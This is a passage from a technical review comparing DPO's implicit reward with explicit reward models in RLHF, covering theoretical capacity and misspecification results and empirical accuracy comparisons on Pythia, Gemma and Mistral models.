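| yes | yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| yes | no | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO never does better and sometimes does worse |
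| no | yes | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF never does better and sometimes does worse |
| no | no | Either can win, except that equal classes give equal solutions |

Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can do worse than RLHF by inverting the toy case's geometry. Two outer answers have reward $r$, and the middle answer has reward 0 and a feature halfway between theirs. The reference model gives all three the same probability. The outer answers pull the policy in opposite directions, so DPO returns the uniform reference policy whatever the values of $r$ and $\beta$. RLHF first learns the correct reward, and its reinforcement-learning stage can then shift probability towards either outer answer and away from the middle one. With $r = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the uniform policy has a value of 0.67, while a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one outer answer has a value of 0.89.

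Swapping the restrictions reverses the result. If the reward must be linear in the feature and the policy is unrestricted, the reward model gives all three answers the same score and RLHF returns the reference model, while DPO recovers the optimal policy. A gap can therefore favour either method, depending on whether the reward class or the policy class is too small.

Collecting new comparisons doesn't necessarily help. In a case that Shi and colleagues checked numerically, online DPO, which collects comparisons of the current policy's answers, ended at the same suboptimal policy as ordinary DPO.

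These results show that gaps can exist, but not that they are large. In one construction where DPO beats RLHF despite RLHF's larger reward class, the difference in value is about 0.000005.

Shi and colleagues also argue that a policy is more likely to lack capacity than a reward model of the same size. A reward model needs to score only finished answers, while a policy has to choose tokens one at a time, and the right adjustment to an early token depends on how the reference model would continue. They express this with a function $q^*$. For the last token, $q^*$ is the true reward of the answer. For an earlier token it is

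$$q^*(y_k) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\big(q^*(s)/\beta\big),$$

where $s$ is the next token.

Suppose that answers have two tokens, that $\beta = 1$, and that only the second token affects the reward: a good ending has reward 2 and a bad one has reward 0. After first token A, the reference model produces the good ending 10% of the time, and after first token B, 90% of the time. Then $q^*$ is 0.49 for A and 1.91 for B. A reward model can ignore the first token, but the optimal policy has to favour B and raise the log-probability of the good ending by 1.51 after A but only 0.09 after B. This makes the policy's task harder, though it doesn't show that any particular transformer can't do it.

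Experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) agreed with the theory's predictions. RLHF did better when Shi and colleagues gave it an accurate reward model and froze the first half of the policy's layers. DPO did better when they left the policy unrestricted and trained only the last layer and the head of the reward model. They imposed both limits deliberately, so the results don't show whether an ordinary fully trained policy falls short.

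### When data are limited

DPO can also be at a disadvantage when both classes contain the right solution. Shi and colleagues show this with a task in which every answer has two tokens, each with $d$ features. Only $k$ of the first token's features affect the reward directly, and $k$ is much smaller than $d$. A reward model has to learn the weights on these few features, but the policy's target for the first token also includes the expected benefit from the second token, which can involve all $d$ features.

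In their theorem, error means the average squared error in reward differences over the $n$ training pairs. With a suitable estimator, the reward model's error is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. For the DPO model, no estimator can guarantee an error below order $d/n$.

The theorem separates the two models only over a certain range of dataset sizes. For $d = 1000$ and $k = 10$, ignoring the unknown constants, the reward model's upper bound with 5,000 pairs is 0.12 and DPO's lower bound is 0.20, so the reward model has the smaller error. With 50,000 pairs, the bounds are 0.037 and 0.02, so the theorem no longer determines which error is smaller.

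Razin and colleagues object, correctly, that the result depends on nonstandard parameterisations and on an estimation method tailored to one particular true reward. The reward model in the theorem adds up a separate linear score at every token, whereas an ordinary reward head uses one hidden vector at the end. The estimator penalises the absolute size of the weights, which favours solutions with few nonzero weights. Shi and colleagues quote an upper bound of order $d/n$ for ordinary maximum likelihood, which corresponds to plain Bradley-Terry training. DPO's lower bound is of the same order. The proof also fixes the second token's weights at their true values and uses training answers that repeat a single token twice.

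Shi and colleagues chose the per-token form so that both models would have the same number of weights. They acknowledge that in a simpler linear model, with one weight vector for the whole answer, the two methods have the same optimum and need the same amount of data.

In a matched comparison, they also trained a DPO model and a reward head from the same fine-tuned GPT-2 Large checkpoint, using between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels the better and the safer answer separately. Every model reached at least 85% training accuracy, and the reward head did better than the DPO model as the data shrank, on both kinds of label. Since both models fitted most of their training pairs, the difference seems to come more from generalisation than from capacity. This agrees with the direction of the theorem, but the experiment doesn't test whether sparsity is the cause.

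### How often each pair appears

If a policy cannot express all the preferences, DPO has to get some of them wrong, and the mix of comparisons in the dataset determines which ones. In the toy case with features 1, 2 and 3, suppose the dataset contains three times as many comparisons of answers 2 and 1 as of answers 2 and 3. The loss is now lowest at a slope of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. The implicit reward ranks the more common pair correctly and ranks answer 3 highest, although judges never prefer it to answer 2.

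Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove a general version. A statistical model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that generated the data. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of implicit rewards that the policy can produce, $r^*$ the true reward, and $n_{a,a'}$ the number of comparisons between answers $a$ and $a'$. With exact preference probabilities and exact optimisation, DPO finds the member of $\mathcal{R}$ that minimises

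$$\sum_{a,a'} n_{a,a'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{a,a'}(r^*)\,\|\,p_{a,a'}(r)\big),$$

where $p_{a,a'}(r)=\sigma(r(a)-r(a'))$ is the probability that $a$ wins. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward, the minimum is zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise each pair pulls on the solution in proportion to its count.

Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has $\theta = 0$. With $\beta = 1$, different mixtures of pairs lead to these results:

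| Comparisons in the data | $\theta$ | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| Almost all A against C | 1.00 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| Almost all A against B | −0.50 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |

When comparisons of A and C dominate, DPO correctly learns that A beats C. This policy can represent that only by raising $\theta$, which makes the best answer, B, less likely and leaves the policy worse than the reference model. Gopalan and colleagues stress that this happens even with unlimited, clean data and a perfect optimiser. In Shi and colleagues' symmetric example, DPO merely failed to improve.

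The example complicates the outcome table. If almost all training comparisons are between A and C, DPO's accuracy on the training pairs would be very high, and it would make errors only on held-out pairs that include B. High training accuracy shows that the policy can rank the training pairs, but limited capacity can still cause held-out errors if the held-out set has a different mixture of pairs.

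An explicit reward model can also be sensitive to the counts, because it minimises the same loss as DPO. The same formula applies, with the model's own reward class in place of $\mathcal{R}$. If the head can give A, B and C any scores, it recovers the right order from any mixture that includes all three pairs. Otherwise, its result also depends on the mixture. In their comparison with RLHF, Gopalan and colleagues assume that the reward model has learned the true reward accurately.

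Apart from the projection formula, most of their analysis uses a flat approximation to the set of implicit rewards around the reference model. The approximation is accurate when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to the reference model. In this region, some changes to the reward have no effect on the policy that RLHF would choose. Their method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of each training answer and uses a penalty to keep the corrections close to changes of this kind. The corrections can then fit the part of the preferences that the policy cannot represent.

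Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on RewardBench 2. Its accuracy rose by 14% relative to the starting model with DPO and by 32% with AuxDPO. The accuracy of Qwen3 0.6B fell by 8% with DPO and rose by 18% with AuxDPO. Accuracy here is how often the policy scored the chosen answer higher than the rejected one, which is closer to ranking accuracy than to reward accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the Llama model's own answers were correct 25% of the time before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO.

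The gains are consistent with misspecification but don't establish it as the cause. The other methods compared, IPO and DPOP, are also variants of DPO, so we can't see what the same backbone could do with a reward head. Gopalan and colleagues infer misspecification because a network has far fewer weights than there are possible prompts and answers. They also note that it usually has far more weights than there are training pairs, so it may well be able to fit every pair. If the gradients of the reference model's log-probabilities for the training answers are linearly independent, only corrections of zero satisfy AuxDPO's constraint exactly. Any benefit would then depend on the penalty enforcing the constraint loosely, and the corrections might be helping in some other way, for example by absorbing noisy labels.

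## Summarisation with Pythia models under identical training settings

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained a reward head and a DPO policy on the same pairs with the same optimiser settings. They mainly wanted to reproduce an earlier OpenAI project that used RLHF to summarise Reddit posts. The comparison with DPO is only one of the paper's 25 numbered details, but it is an early and unusually well-matched test.

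### The models and the data

Huang and colleagues used three models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on 116,722 Reddit posts with human-written summaries. They then added a randomly initialised reward head to each fine-tuned checkpoint to make an explicit reward model, and used the same checkpoint as the reference model for DPO.

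Huang and colleagues trained both models for one pass through the same 92,858 preference pairs in the same order. The batch size was 64, which gives about 1,450 updates, and the optimiser was AdamW with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$. DPO also needs a value for $\beta$, which they set to 0.05 to match the KL penalty in their reinforcement-learning runs with proximal policy optimization (PPO). They ran the experiment with four random seeds at each model size.

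The summaries are short. In the preference data, the median preferred summary has 32 tokens and the median rejected one has 30, although some run to 169.

The validation pairs are harder than the training pairs. Each pair compares summaries from two sources, usually versions of a language model. The training set contains 47 combinations of sources, and the validation set contains 241. Lin and colleagues call this kind of change a response shift. Validation accuracy therefore partly measures how well a reward generalises to unfamiliar kinds of answer.

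### Validation accuracy

The table gives the explicit models' average accuracy over four seeds, with the standard deviation between seeds.

| Validation pairs | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, all pairs | 62.8 ± 0.2% | 66.9 ± 0.3% | 68.9 ± 0.4% |
| Reddit summaries, confidence rating 4 | 58.0 ± 0.6% | 56.2 ± 0.9% | 58.9 ± 0.6% |
| Reddit summaries, confidence rating 9 | 69.4 ± 0.7% | 74.4 ± 0.6% | 76.5 ± 0.9% |
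| News summaries | 62.7 ± 1.3% | 66.5 ± 1.0% | 68.6 ± 0.3% |

DPO's implicit reward had lower validation accuracy than the reward head on the Reddit summaries at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. Huang and colleagues show the DPO accuracies only on a graph, so the exact gap is hard to state. Their list of released checkpoints and training logs also omits the DPO runs.

Much of the shortfall in the explicit accuracies probably comes from the labels. Accuracy is highest at the two ends of the raters' confidence scale and lowest near the middle. For the 6.9B model, it is 79.5% at a rating of 1, 58.9% at 4, 58.1% at 6 and 76.5% at 9. Huang and colleagues read 1 as very low confidence and find the high accuracy there puzzling. It would make sense if 1 and 9 both marked strong preferences, one for each summary. On that reading, the models do worst on the pairs that the raters found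 close.

The explicit reward models were about as accurate on news summaries, which they had never trained on, as on Reddit summaries. Huang and colleagues compared these models with DPO only on the Reddit data, so the experiment doesn't show whether DPO's implicit reward transfers to news equally well.

The comparison also doesn't show whether DPO fitted its training pairs badly or fitted them well and generalised badly. Huang and colleagues plot training accuracy for both models, but this is normally computed on each batch before the model has learned from it, so in a single pass it measures accuracy on new pairs from the training distribution. Measuring fit would require scoring the training pairs again after the last update.

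### Why both of DPO's rewards fell

During DPO training, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected summaries generally decreased. The explicit model's rewards for preferred summaries fluctuated with no clear trend. DPO's ranking can stay correct when both rewards fall, as long as the rejected summary's reward falls further.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained DPO on the same summarisation data and the same three sizes of Pythia. They explain why preferred answers should be expected to lose reward. Suppose the preferred answers were typical samples from the reference model. Their average log-ratio would then be

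$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big),$$

which is zero at the start of training and negative as soon as the policy changes. The assumption is reasonable if developers have fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred answers. It holds only loosely for Huang and colleagues, who fine-tuned theirs on human-written summaries and then took preference pairs from many different sources.

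The lost probability has to go to answers outside the pairs, and the DPO loss does little to restrict which ones. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained a model with DPO on a small artificial task with a single preference pair, and a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences absent from the data.

This doesn't necessarily make the policy's summaries worse. In the Pythia experiments, the win rate rose at first as the preferred answers lost reward, and fell only once that loss passed a certain point. Huang and colleagues also print sample summaries scored by their 6.9B explicit reward model. For a post about falling in love with a friend, the 1B DPO model's summary scored 1.35 and the supervised model's scored −3.42. A single example proves little, but DPO can evidently improve a summary while the implicit rewards in its training data decline.

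### One score at the end or a sum over every token

Huang and colleagues suggested three possible causes for DPO's lower accuracy but didn't test them separately. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) and Razin and colleagues later examined the reference term and the intermediate tokens.

The first suspected cause is that the explicit model's loss uses only the score at the end-of-text token, while DPO's loss uses the probability of every token in the answer. The reward head can also score earlier tokens, but training doesn't make those scores meaningful. For one summary, the 1B reward model's output was −4.87 at the first token, 0.24 at the second-last and 0.65 at the end, where the score counts as the reward. Huang and colleagues found that the scores at earlier tokens were almost always negative, whatever the summary.

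Suppose two summaries of the same post are identical until the tenth token, where one correctly has "boyfriend" and the other has "brother". The log-ratios of the first nine tokens are the same in both and cancel in the margin. From the tenth token on, every token contributes, including words the two summaries share, because the words before them now differ. The policy can rank the pair correctly by making "brother" less likely at that position, but random changes in the probabilities of the later words can outweigh this. The explicit model can compute one score for each summary after processing all of its tokens.

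This cause is plausible, though "one token against many" overstates the difference. The final hidden vector depends on those of all earlier tokens, so the explicit model's gradients also change how the backbone processes the whole summary. The explicit model's score need not depend on wording unrelated to quality, whereas the implicit reward always includes a term for that wording.

### How far the probabilities must move

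The second suspected cause is $\beta$, which appears in DPO's loss but not in the explicit model's. The third is that DPO may be harder to optimise because its reward is a difference between two models' log-probabilities. A linear head can easily change the reward by a large amount, but DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to do so. These two causes overlap, since $\beta$ determines how much those probabilities have to change.

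Let $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ be the changes in log-probability, relative to the reference model, of the preferred and the rejected summary. The reward margin is $\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)$. For a margin of 1 at $\beta = 0.05$, the policy needs

$$\Delta_w-\Delta_l = \frac{1}{0.05} = 20 \text{ nats}.$$

If the two summaries share the change equally, the preferred one gains 10 nats and becomes about 22,000 times more likely, while the rejected one loses 10 nats and becomes about 22,000 times less likely. If each summary has 50 tokens and the change is spread evenly, it comes to 0.2 nats per token, which makes each preferred token 22% more probable and each rejected token 18% less probable. At the median lengths in this dataset, the change is a little over 0.3 nats per token.

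| $\beta$ | Change needed for a margin of 1 | Per token, in two 50-token summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 nats | 0.2 nats |
| 0.1 | 10 nats | 0.1 nats |
| 0.5 | 2 nats | 0.02 nats |

The last row gives the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for the same summarisation task when they introduced DPO. With it, their policy had to move a tenth as far from the reference model to reach the same margin.

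In practice the change can't be equal across tokens. A token that the reference model already gives a probability of 0.9 can gain at most 0.11 nats, because no probability exceeds 1. Less predictable tokens have to gain more, or the rejected summary has to lose more, since a log-probability can fall without limit. If only five tokens in each summary account for the whole change, each has to move by 2 nats, which changes its probability by a factor of 7.4.

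The reward head needs a much smaller change. Huang and colleagues drew its initial weights at random with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the hidden vector. The squares of $d$ such weights add up to about 1, so the weight vector has a length of about 1. Moving the two hidden vectors apart by one unit in the head's direction therefore increases the margin by about 1. Training can also enlarge the head's weights, which increases the margin on every pair that the model already ranks correctly.

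The difference in scale doesn't by itself explain a difference in accuracy, because reward accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin. If the policy moves by one nat in the right direction, the margin is 0.05 and the pair counts as correct. The loss has barely changed, from 0.693 to 0.668, and the pair's gradient weight is still 0.49, so the pair continues to influence training. A small $\beta$ could lower accuracy if the run ended before the policy had corrected the difficult pairs, or if the large movements needed for easy pairs disturbed the ranking of others. Huang and colleagues' results don't distinguish these possibilities from each other or from the effect of summing over tokens.

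Changing $\beta$ may also affect what the policy learns. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured how well the length of a DPO model's own summaries predicted their implicit reward. Length was a better predictor in the 1B model than in the larger ones, and at every size it predicted better when the policy stayed closer to the reference model. They suggest that a policy relies more on simple features when it has limited capacity or is kept close to the reference model. If so, a $\beta$ as low as 0.05 should make the policy rely less on length, and raising $\beta$ to reduce how far the policy has to move could increase that reliance.

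### One learning rate for two models

Huang and colleagues consider the comparison fair because the hyperparameters and the order of the pairs were the same. This rules out some explanations for the explicit model's better result, such as more data, longer training or a better starting checkpoint. The result also held for every seed, so an unlucky initialisation is not a convincing explanation either.

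But equal settings can favour one of the models. Huang and colleagues used a single learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO to make their work easier to reproduce, whereas the OpenAI project had searched for the best rate at each stage. They then used the same rate, $3\times10^{-6}$, for DPO, so there is no evidence that it was the best rate for either reward model.

Other researchers have used different learning rates for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues used $1\times10^{-6}$ by default, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used $5\times10^{-7}$ with the same Pythia sizes and summarisation data. *Pre-DPO* (2025), which calls tuning crucial for preference optimisation, searched between $3\times10^{-7}$ and $1\times10^{-6}$. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) used $2\times10^{-7}$ for a 1.4B model and $5\times10^{-6}$ for a 2.8B model on another dataset.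 These two rates differ 25-fold, though both were meant to get the best out of DPO. The rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ is within this range but higher than most of these values.

If the learning rate was wrong, it could have been too high or too low. Other studies used lower rates, which suggests that the DPO updates may have been too large. But those studies also used different values of $\beta$ and, in some cases, a different optimiser, so their learning rates are only a rough guide. The 20-nat calculation suggests instead that the policy had further to move and might have needed larger updates or more of them.

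Razin and colleagues' formula for a gradient step does not settle the question either. Its factor of $\beta^2$ is only 0.0025 here, but two 30-token summaries contribute 900 terms, one for each pairing of a token from the first with a token from the second, and this number of terms could in principle offset the small factor.

AdamW complicates the comparison further. It divides the average gradient for each weight by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant, which was $10^{-5}$ here. Multiplying all the gradients by $\beta$ hardly changes the update if they are much larger than the constant, but shrinks it in proportion to $\beta$ if they are much smaller.

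All the runs used the same learning rate. If that rate suited DPO badly, that alone could have made DPO lose at every model size and with every seed, so running more seeds would not remove this problem.

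## Equal fit on familiar data, lower accuracy on unfamiliar data

The Pythia comparison did not show whether DPO had fitted its training pairs badly or had fitted them well but generalised badly. Later in 2024, Lin and colleagues tested both kinds of reward on new pairs. On average, the implicit reward was as accurate as the explicit one on pairs from the training source, but about three percentage points less accurate on pairs from other sources. In 2025, Razin, Lin and colleagues investigated the cause of this gap.

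### Three models and six datasets

Lin and colleagues started with instruction-tuned Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and a fine-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion. From each, they trained a DPO policy and an explicit reward model on one of three preference datasets, with three random seeds. They then measured reward accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on the five other datasets. The sizes below are their own counts.

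| Dataset | Prompts | Pairs | Judge | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | mixture of instruction and question datasets | 340,000 | GPT-4 | training and testing |
| HH-RLHF | conversations with an AI assistant | 115,000 | people | training and testing |
| Arena | chats from the Chatbot Arena website | 22,000 | people | training and testing |
| Nectar | mixture of chat and instruction datasets | 365,000 | GPT-4 | testing |
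| Summarisation | Reddit posts to summarise | 92,000 | people | testing |
| WebGPT | questions from a Reddit forum | 13,000 | people | testing |

Datasets can differ in who judged the answers, as well as in the prompts and answers themselves. A reward trained on GPT-4's choices may score badly on HH-RLHF simply because the human annotators preferred different things, and no parameterisation would fix that. Some datasets also share prompts. Nectar takes some of its prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, so it isn't wholly unfamiliar to a model trained on either.

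### Accuracy on the training source and elsewhere

Each figure is an average over the three seeds, and the last two columns also average over the five other datasets.

| Model | Training data | Implicit, held-out | Explicit, held-out | Implicit, other sources | Explicit, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 74.6% | 75.3% | 59.2% | 62.2% |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8% | 70.8% | 59.7% | 64.1% |
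| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8% | 77.5% | 62.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 81.2% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9% | 82.5% | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 81.1% | 78.8% | 62.6% | 64.6% |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7% | 72.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7% | 81.6% | 66.4% | 69.2% |

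On held-out pairs from the training source, the explicit reward was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward in 52% of comparisons, which would be 14 of the 27 combinations of model, dataset and seed. On pairs from other sources, it was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons.

Lin and colleagues report a mean drop of 3% and a maximum drop of 7% for the implicit reward. The mean is the gap between the two rewards on out-of-distribution data, where the table shows an average accuracy of 66.3% for the explicit reward and 63.5% for the implicit one. Accuracy falls much more between data from the training source and data from elsewhere, by 10.4 points for the explicit reward and 13.2 for the implicit one, so most of that loss is common to both. No row of the table has a gap above 4.9 points, so the 7% maximum presumably comes from a single test set or run.

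The two rewards tie on held-out pairs only on average, with each ahead in some settings. With Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward was 3.6 points more accurate than the reward head on held-out pairs but 2 points less accurate on other sources. That reversal is hard to explain if DPO had simply produced a worse model. The Arena results for Gemma-7B are less informative because accuracy varied by more than 3 points between seeds.

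### Results for individual test sets

For Gemma-2B, the appendix also gives the accuracy on each test set. Each cell shows the implicit reward first and the explicit reward second.

| Test set | Trained on Arena | Trained on HH-RLHF | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 72.9 / 74.1% | 62.6 / 67.4% | 71.1 / 74.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 52.4 / 54.2% | 70.8 / 70.4% | 56.8 / 58.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 67.0 / 66.2% | 60.1 / 63.9% | 74.2 / 77.7% |
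| Nectar | 68.8 / 67.8% | 64.0 / 68.9% | 65.4 / 69.7% |
| Summarisation | 55.2 / 58.7% | 56.5 / 55.2% | 60.6 / 62.5% |
| WebGPT | 58.6 / 59.1% | 59.6 / 59.5% | 57.3 / 62.2% |

The explicit reward leads in 11 of the 15 out-of-distribution cells, which is less one-sided than the figure of over 90% suggests. Its largest lead, 5 points, comes from training on HH-RLHF and testing on Nectar. Lin and colleagues point out that the implicit reward does slightly better when trained on Arena and tested on Nectar, which are both chat datasets, and does badly when the prompts and answers both change a lot. The summaries fit that pattern poorly, because they look nothing like HH-RLHF conversations, yet the implicit reward trained on those conversations was 1.3 points ahead.

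A one-point gap in this table is weak evidence of a real difference, because the table gives no standard deviations and its figures don't average to those in the previous table. For the models trained on Arena, the mean gap is 0.8 points in this table and 3 points in the previous one, perhaps because this table's figures come from a single seed.

There was a larger exception on RewardBench, where the implicit reward of the Gemma-2B model trained on Arena averaged 60.1%, against 56.3% for the explicit reward. The explicit reward led by 6.9 points after training on HH-RLHF and by 5.7 points after training on UltraFeedback. Lin and colleagues suggest that Arena training helped DPO because two of RewardBench's categories consist of chat. But DPO's biggest lead was in the reasoning category, 73.6% to 62.0%, and the explicit reward led that category by 11 points after UltraFeedback training. Razin's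 team later found that the direction of the gap depends on the kind of distribution shift.

### Changing the prompts or the answers

A change of dataset alters several things at once, so Lin and colleagues also ran two more controlled tests with Gemma-2B.

For the prompt shift, they trained both models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The same group of people had judged all the summaries. Huang and colleagues had already found that an explicit reward generalizes well to news summaries, but had not tested DPO on them. DPO's implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one on the news summaries. The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the prompts, since news summaries also use different words from Reddit summaries.

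The test on new responses is better controlled because the prompts and the judge stayed the same. Lin and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's validation prompts and generated new answers with two versions of Llama 3 8B, one of which had been through several rounds of DPO. GPT-4 then judged the new pairs under UltraFeedback's original protocol. The explicit reward was again more accurate. Both controlled results appear only in a graph and cover a single model.

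### Labelling new pairs for further training

In iterative DPO, a reward labels fresh answers from the policy in every round, so response shift is built into the procedure. Lin and colleagues first trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then repeated these steps on a new set of prompts:

1. Sample eight answers to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them with the reward.
3. Make a preference pair from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers.
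4. Train the policy on the new pairs with DPO.

They ran the procedure once with an explicit reward trained on UltraFeedback and once with the implicit reward of the first DPO policy. They evaluated the results on AlpacaEval, a benchmark where a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers.

| Reward that labels the pairs | Original model | After first DPO run | After round 1 | After round 2 |
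|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

Two rounds with the explicit reward raised the win rate by 3.8 points, and two rounds with the implicit reward raised it by 1 point. In both cases, almost all of the improvement came in the first round.

Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the explicit reward's greater robustness. That is plausible, but for this model and training set the explicit reward was also 2.7 points more accurate on held-out pairs, so it might have labelled better even without a distribution shift. Labelling with the implicit reward may have another disadvantage, because in the first round the policy that generates the answers also scores them. If its first DPO run made some flaw more probable, the implicit reward will tend to score answers with that flaw highly, and the next run will reinforce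 it. An explicit reward also makes errors, but they need not match the policy's. The paper reports one win rate per round, with no measure of variation between runs.

### Capacity, optimisation and generalisation

According to the abstract, the implicit reward "fits the training dataset comparably". If so, limited capacity and failure to optimise cannot explain the gap on these data, which leaves generalisation. But the paper gives no training accuracies. Its in-distribution figures are for held-out pairs, and in their summary on Apple's website, Lin and colleagues make the narrower claim that the two rewards perform similarly on in-distribution data.

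Held-out accuracy is arguably better evidence on this point than training accuracy would have been, because a model can't achieve it by memorising pairs. When the implicit reward ranks new HH-RLHF pairs as well as a reward head does, the log-ratio must be able to express those preferences about as well as the head, and DPO training must have found weights that express them.

Gemma-2B's implicit reward ranked only 52.4% of HH-RLHF pairs correctly after training on Arena, but 70.8% after training on HH-RLHF, level with the explicit reward. This model's log-ratio can therefore rank HH-RLHF pairs, so the low score after training on Arena must have another cause.

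This check doesn't rule out every capacity limit, because there may be no single setting of the policy's weights that ranks both Arena and HH-RLHF pairs well. Gopalan and colleagues showed that a policy that can't express all the preferences will fit the comparisons that dominate its training data and may misrank the rest. Training both models on a mixture of all the sources would test this, but Lin and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time. If the implicit reward matched the explicit one on every source after training on the mixture, a capacity limit would be very unlikely.

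The fit was also not fully equal on UltraFeedback. The explicit reward scored higher than DPO's implicit reward on held-out pairs, by 2.7 points with Gemma-2B and 2.6 with Gemma-7B. Weaker optimisation or capacity could still explain part of DPO's lower accuracy on that dataset.

### Different training settings for each model

Huang and colleagues trained both models with the same learning rate, whereas Lin and colleagues searched for good settings for each. They used one pass through the data at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ for the reward head, and two passes at $1\times10^{-6}$ with $\beta = 0.03$ for DPO. Tuning each model separately avoids handicapping DPO with a rate that suits only the reward head, but the two models then differ in more than their parameterisation.

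The search results for Gemma-7B on UltraFeedback include several settings that both models tried:

| Passes | Learning rate | Explicit | Implicit, $\beta = 0.03$ | Implicit, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 81.1% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| 1 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 81.4% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 81.2% | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| 2 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 80.9% | 80.2% | 79.9% |

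The explicit reward is more accurate in every row, by 0.7 to 3 points, so the unequal settings didn't create its advantage on UltraFeedback. DPO was more sensitive to the settings. At the lower learning rate with $\beta = 0.03$, a second pass raised its accuracy by 2.4 points, while the explicit reward's accuracy barely changed. A comparison limited to one pass at that rate would have exaggerated the gap.

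These accuracies all come from UltraFeedback's validation pairs, which were also used to choose the settings. The best settings for other sources might differ. For instance, DPO's second pass could have improved held-out accuracy while tying the policy more closely to the wording of its training answers. However, Razin and colleagues found that their results held across several learning rates and values of $\beta$.

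Lin and colleagues then reused the UltraFeedback settings for the other two training sets. Arena is much smaller than UltraFeedback, so one pass through it gives the explicit reward far fewer updates, and DPO gets twice as many as the explicit reward. The explicit reward may have been undertrained on Arena, which could explain why DPO led by about 2 points on held-out Arena pairs with both 7B models. If so, better settings would weaken the finding of equal accuracy on familiar data.

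### Small models and the effect of size

The models are small, and the gap seems to depend on size. The explicit reward's average accuracy lead over DPO on data from other sources fell from 3.7 points with Gemma-2B to 1.4 with Gemma-7B. On held-out pairs, DPO went from 1.1 points behind to 1 point ahead.

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 abstract, reports that the DPO objective needs more model capacity to fit well than an explicit reward does, which may explain the lower accuracy. It attributes this need to large vocabularies with many rare tokens, which make learning inefficient when the loss acts directly on token probabilities, and proposes removing the log-softmax step from the implicit reward. The abstract gives no figures, and even if DPO needs more capacity, a model with 7 billion parameters may have enough.

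The Gemma trend is based on two model sizes from one family. Mistral-7B, which is similar in size to the larger Gemma model, still had an average gap of 3.2 points on data from other sources, nearly as large as Gemma-2B's.

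## Three reward models on one backbone, and the dispute over generation and verification

DPO's implicit reward differs from a reward head in two ways. It sums log-probabilities over all the tokens of an answer, and it subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities from the policy's. Lin and colleagues changed both at once, so their results can't show which one lowers accuracy. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) separated the two changes by training a third reward model that sums log-probabilities but subtracts nothing. Each change made the reward worse. Swamy and colleagues argue that summing hurts because a policy is harder to learn than a reward, but Razin and colleagues dispute that this explains reward accuracy.

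Two-stage RLHF fits a reward model to preference pairs and then optimises a policy against it. The work began with the question of why this often gives better policies than training directly on the pairs, as DPO does. Direct training should lose nothing, because a reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than the pairs it learned from, and answers that a policy samples for itself add no new human judgements.

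### When both methods should find the same policy

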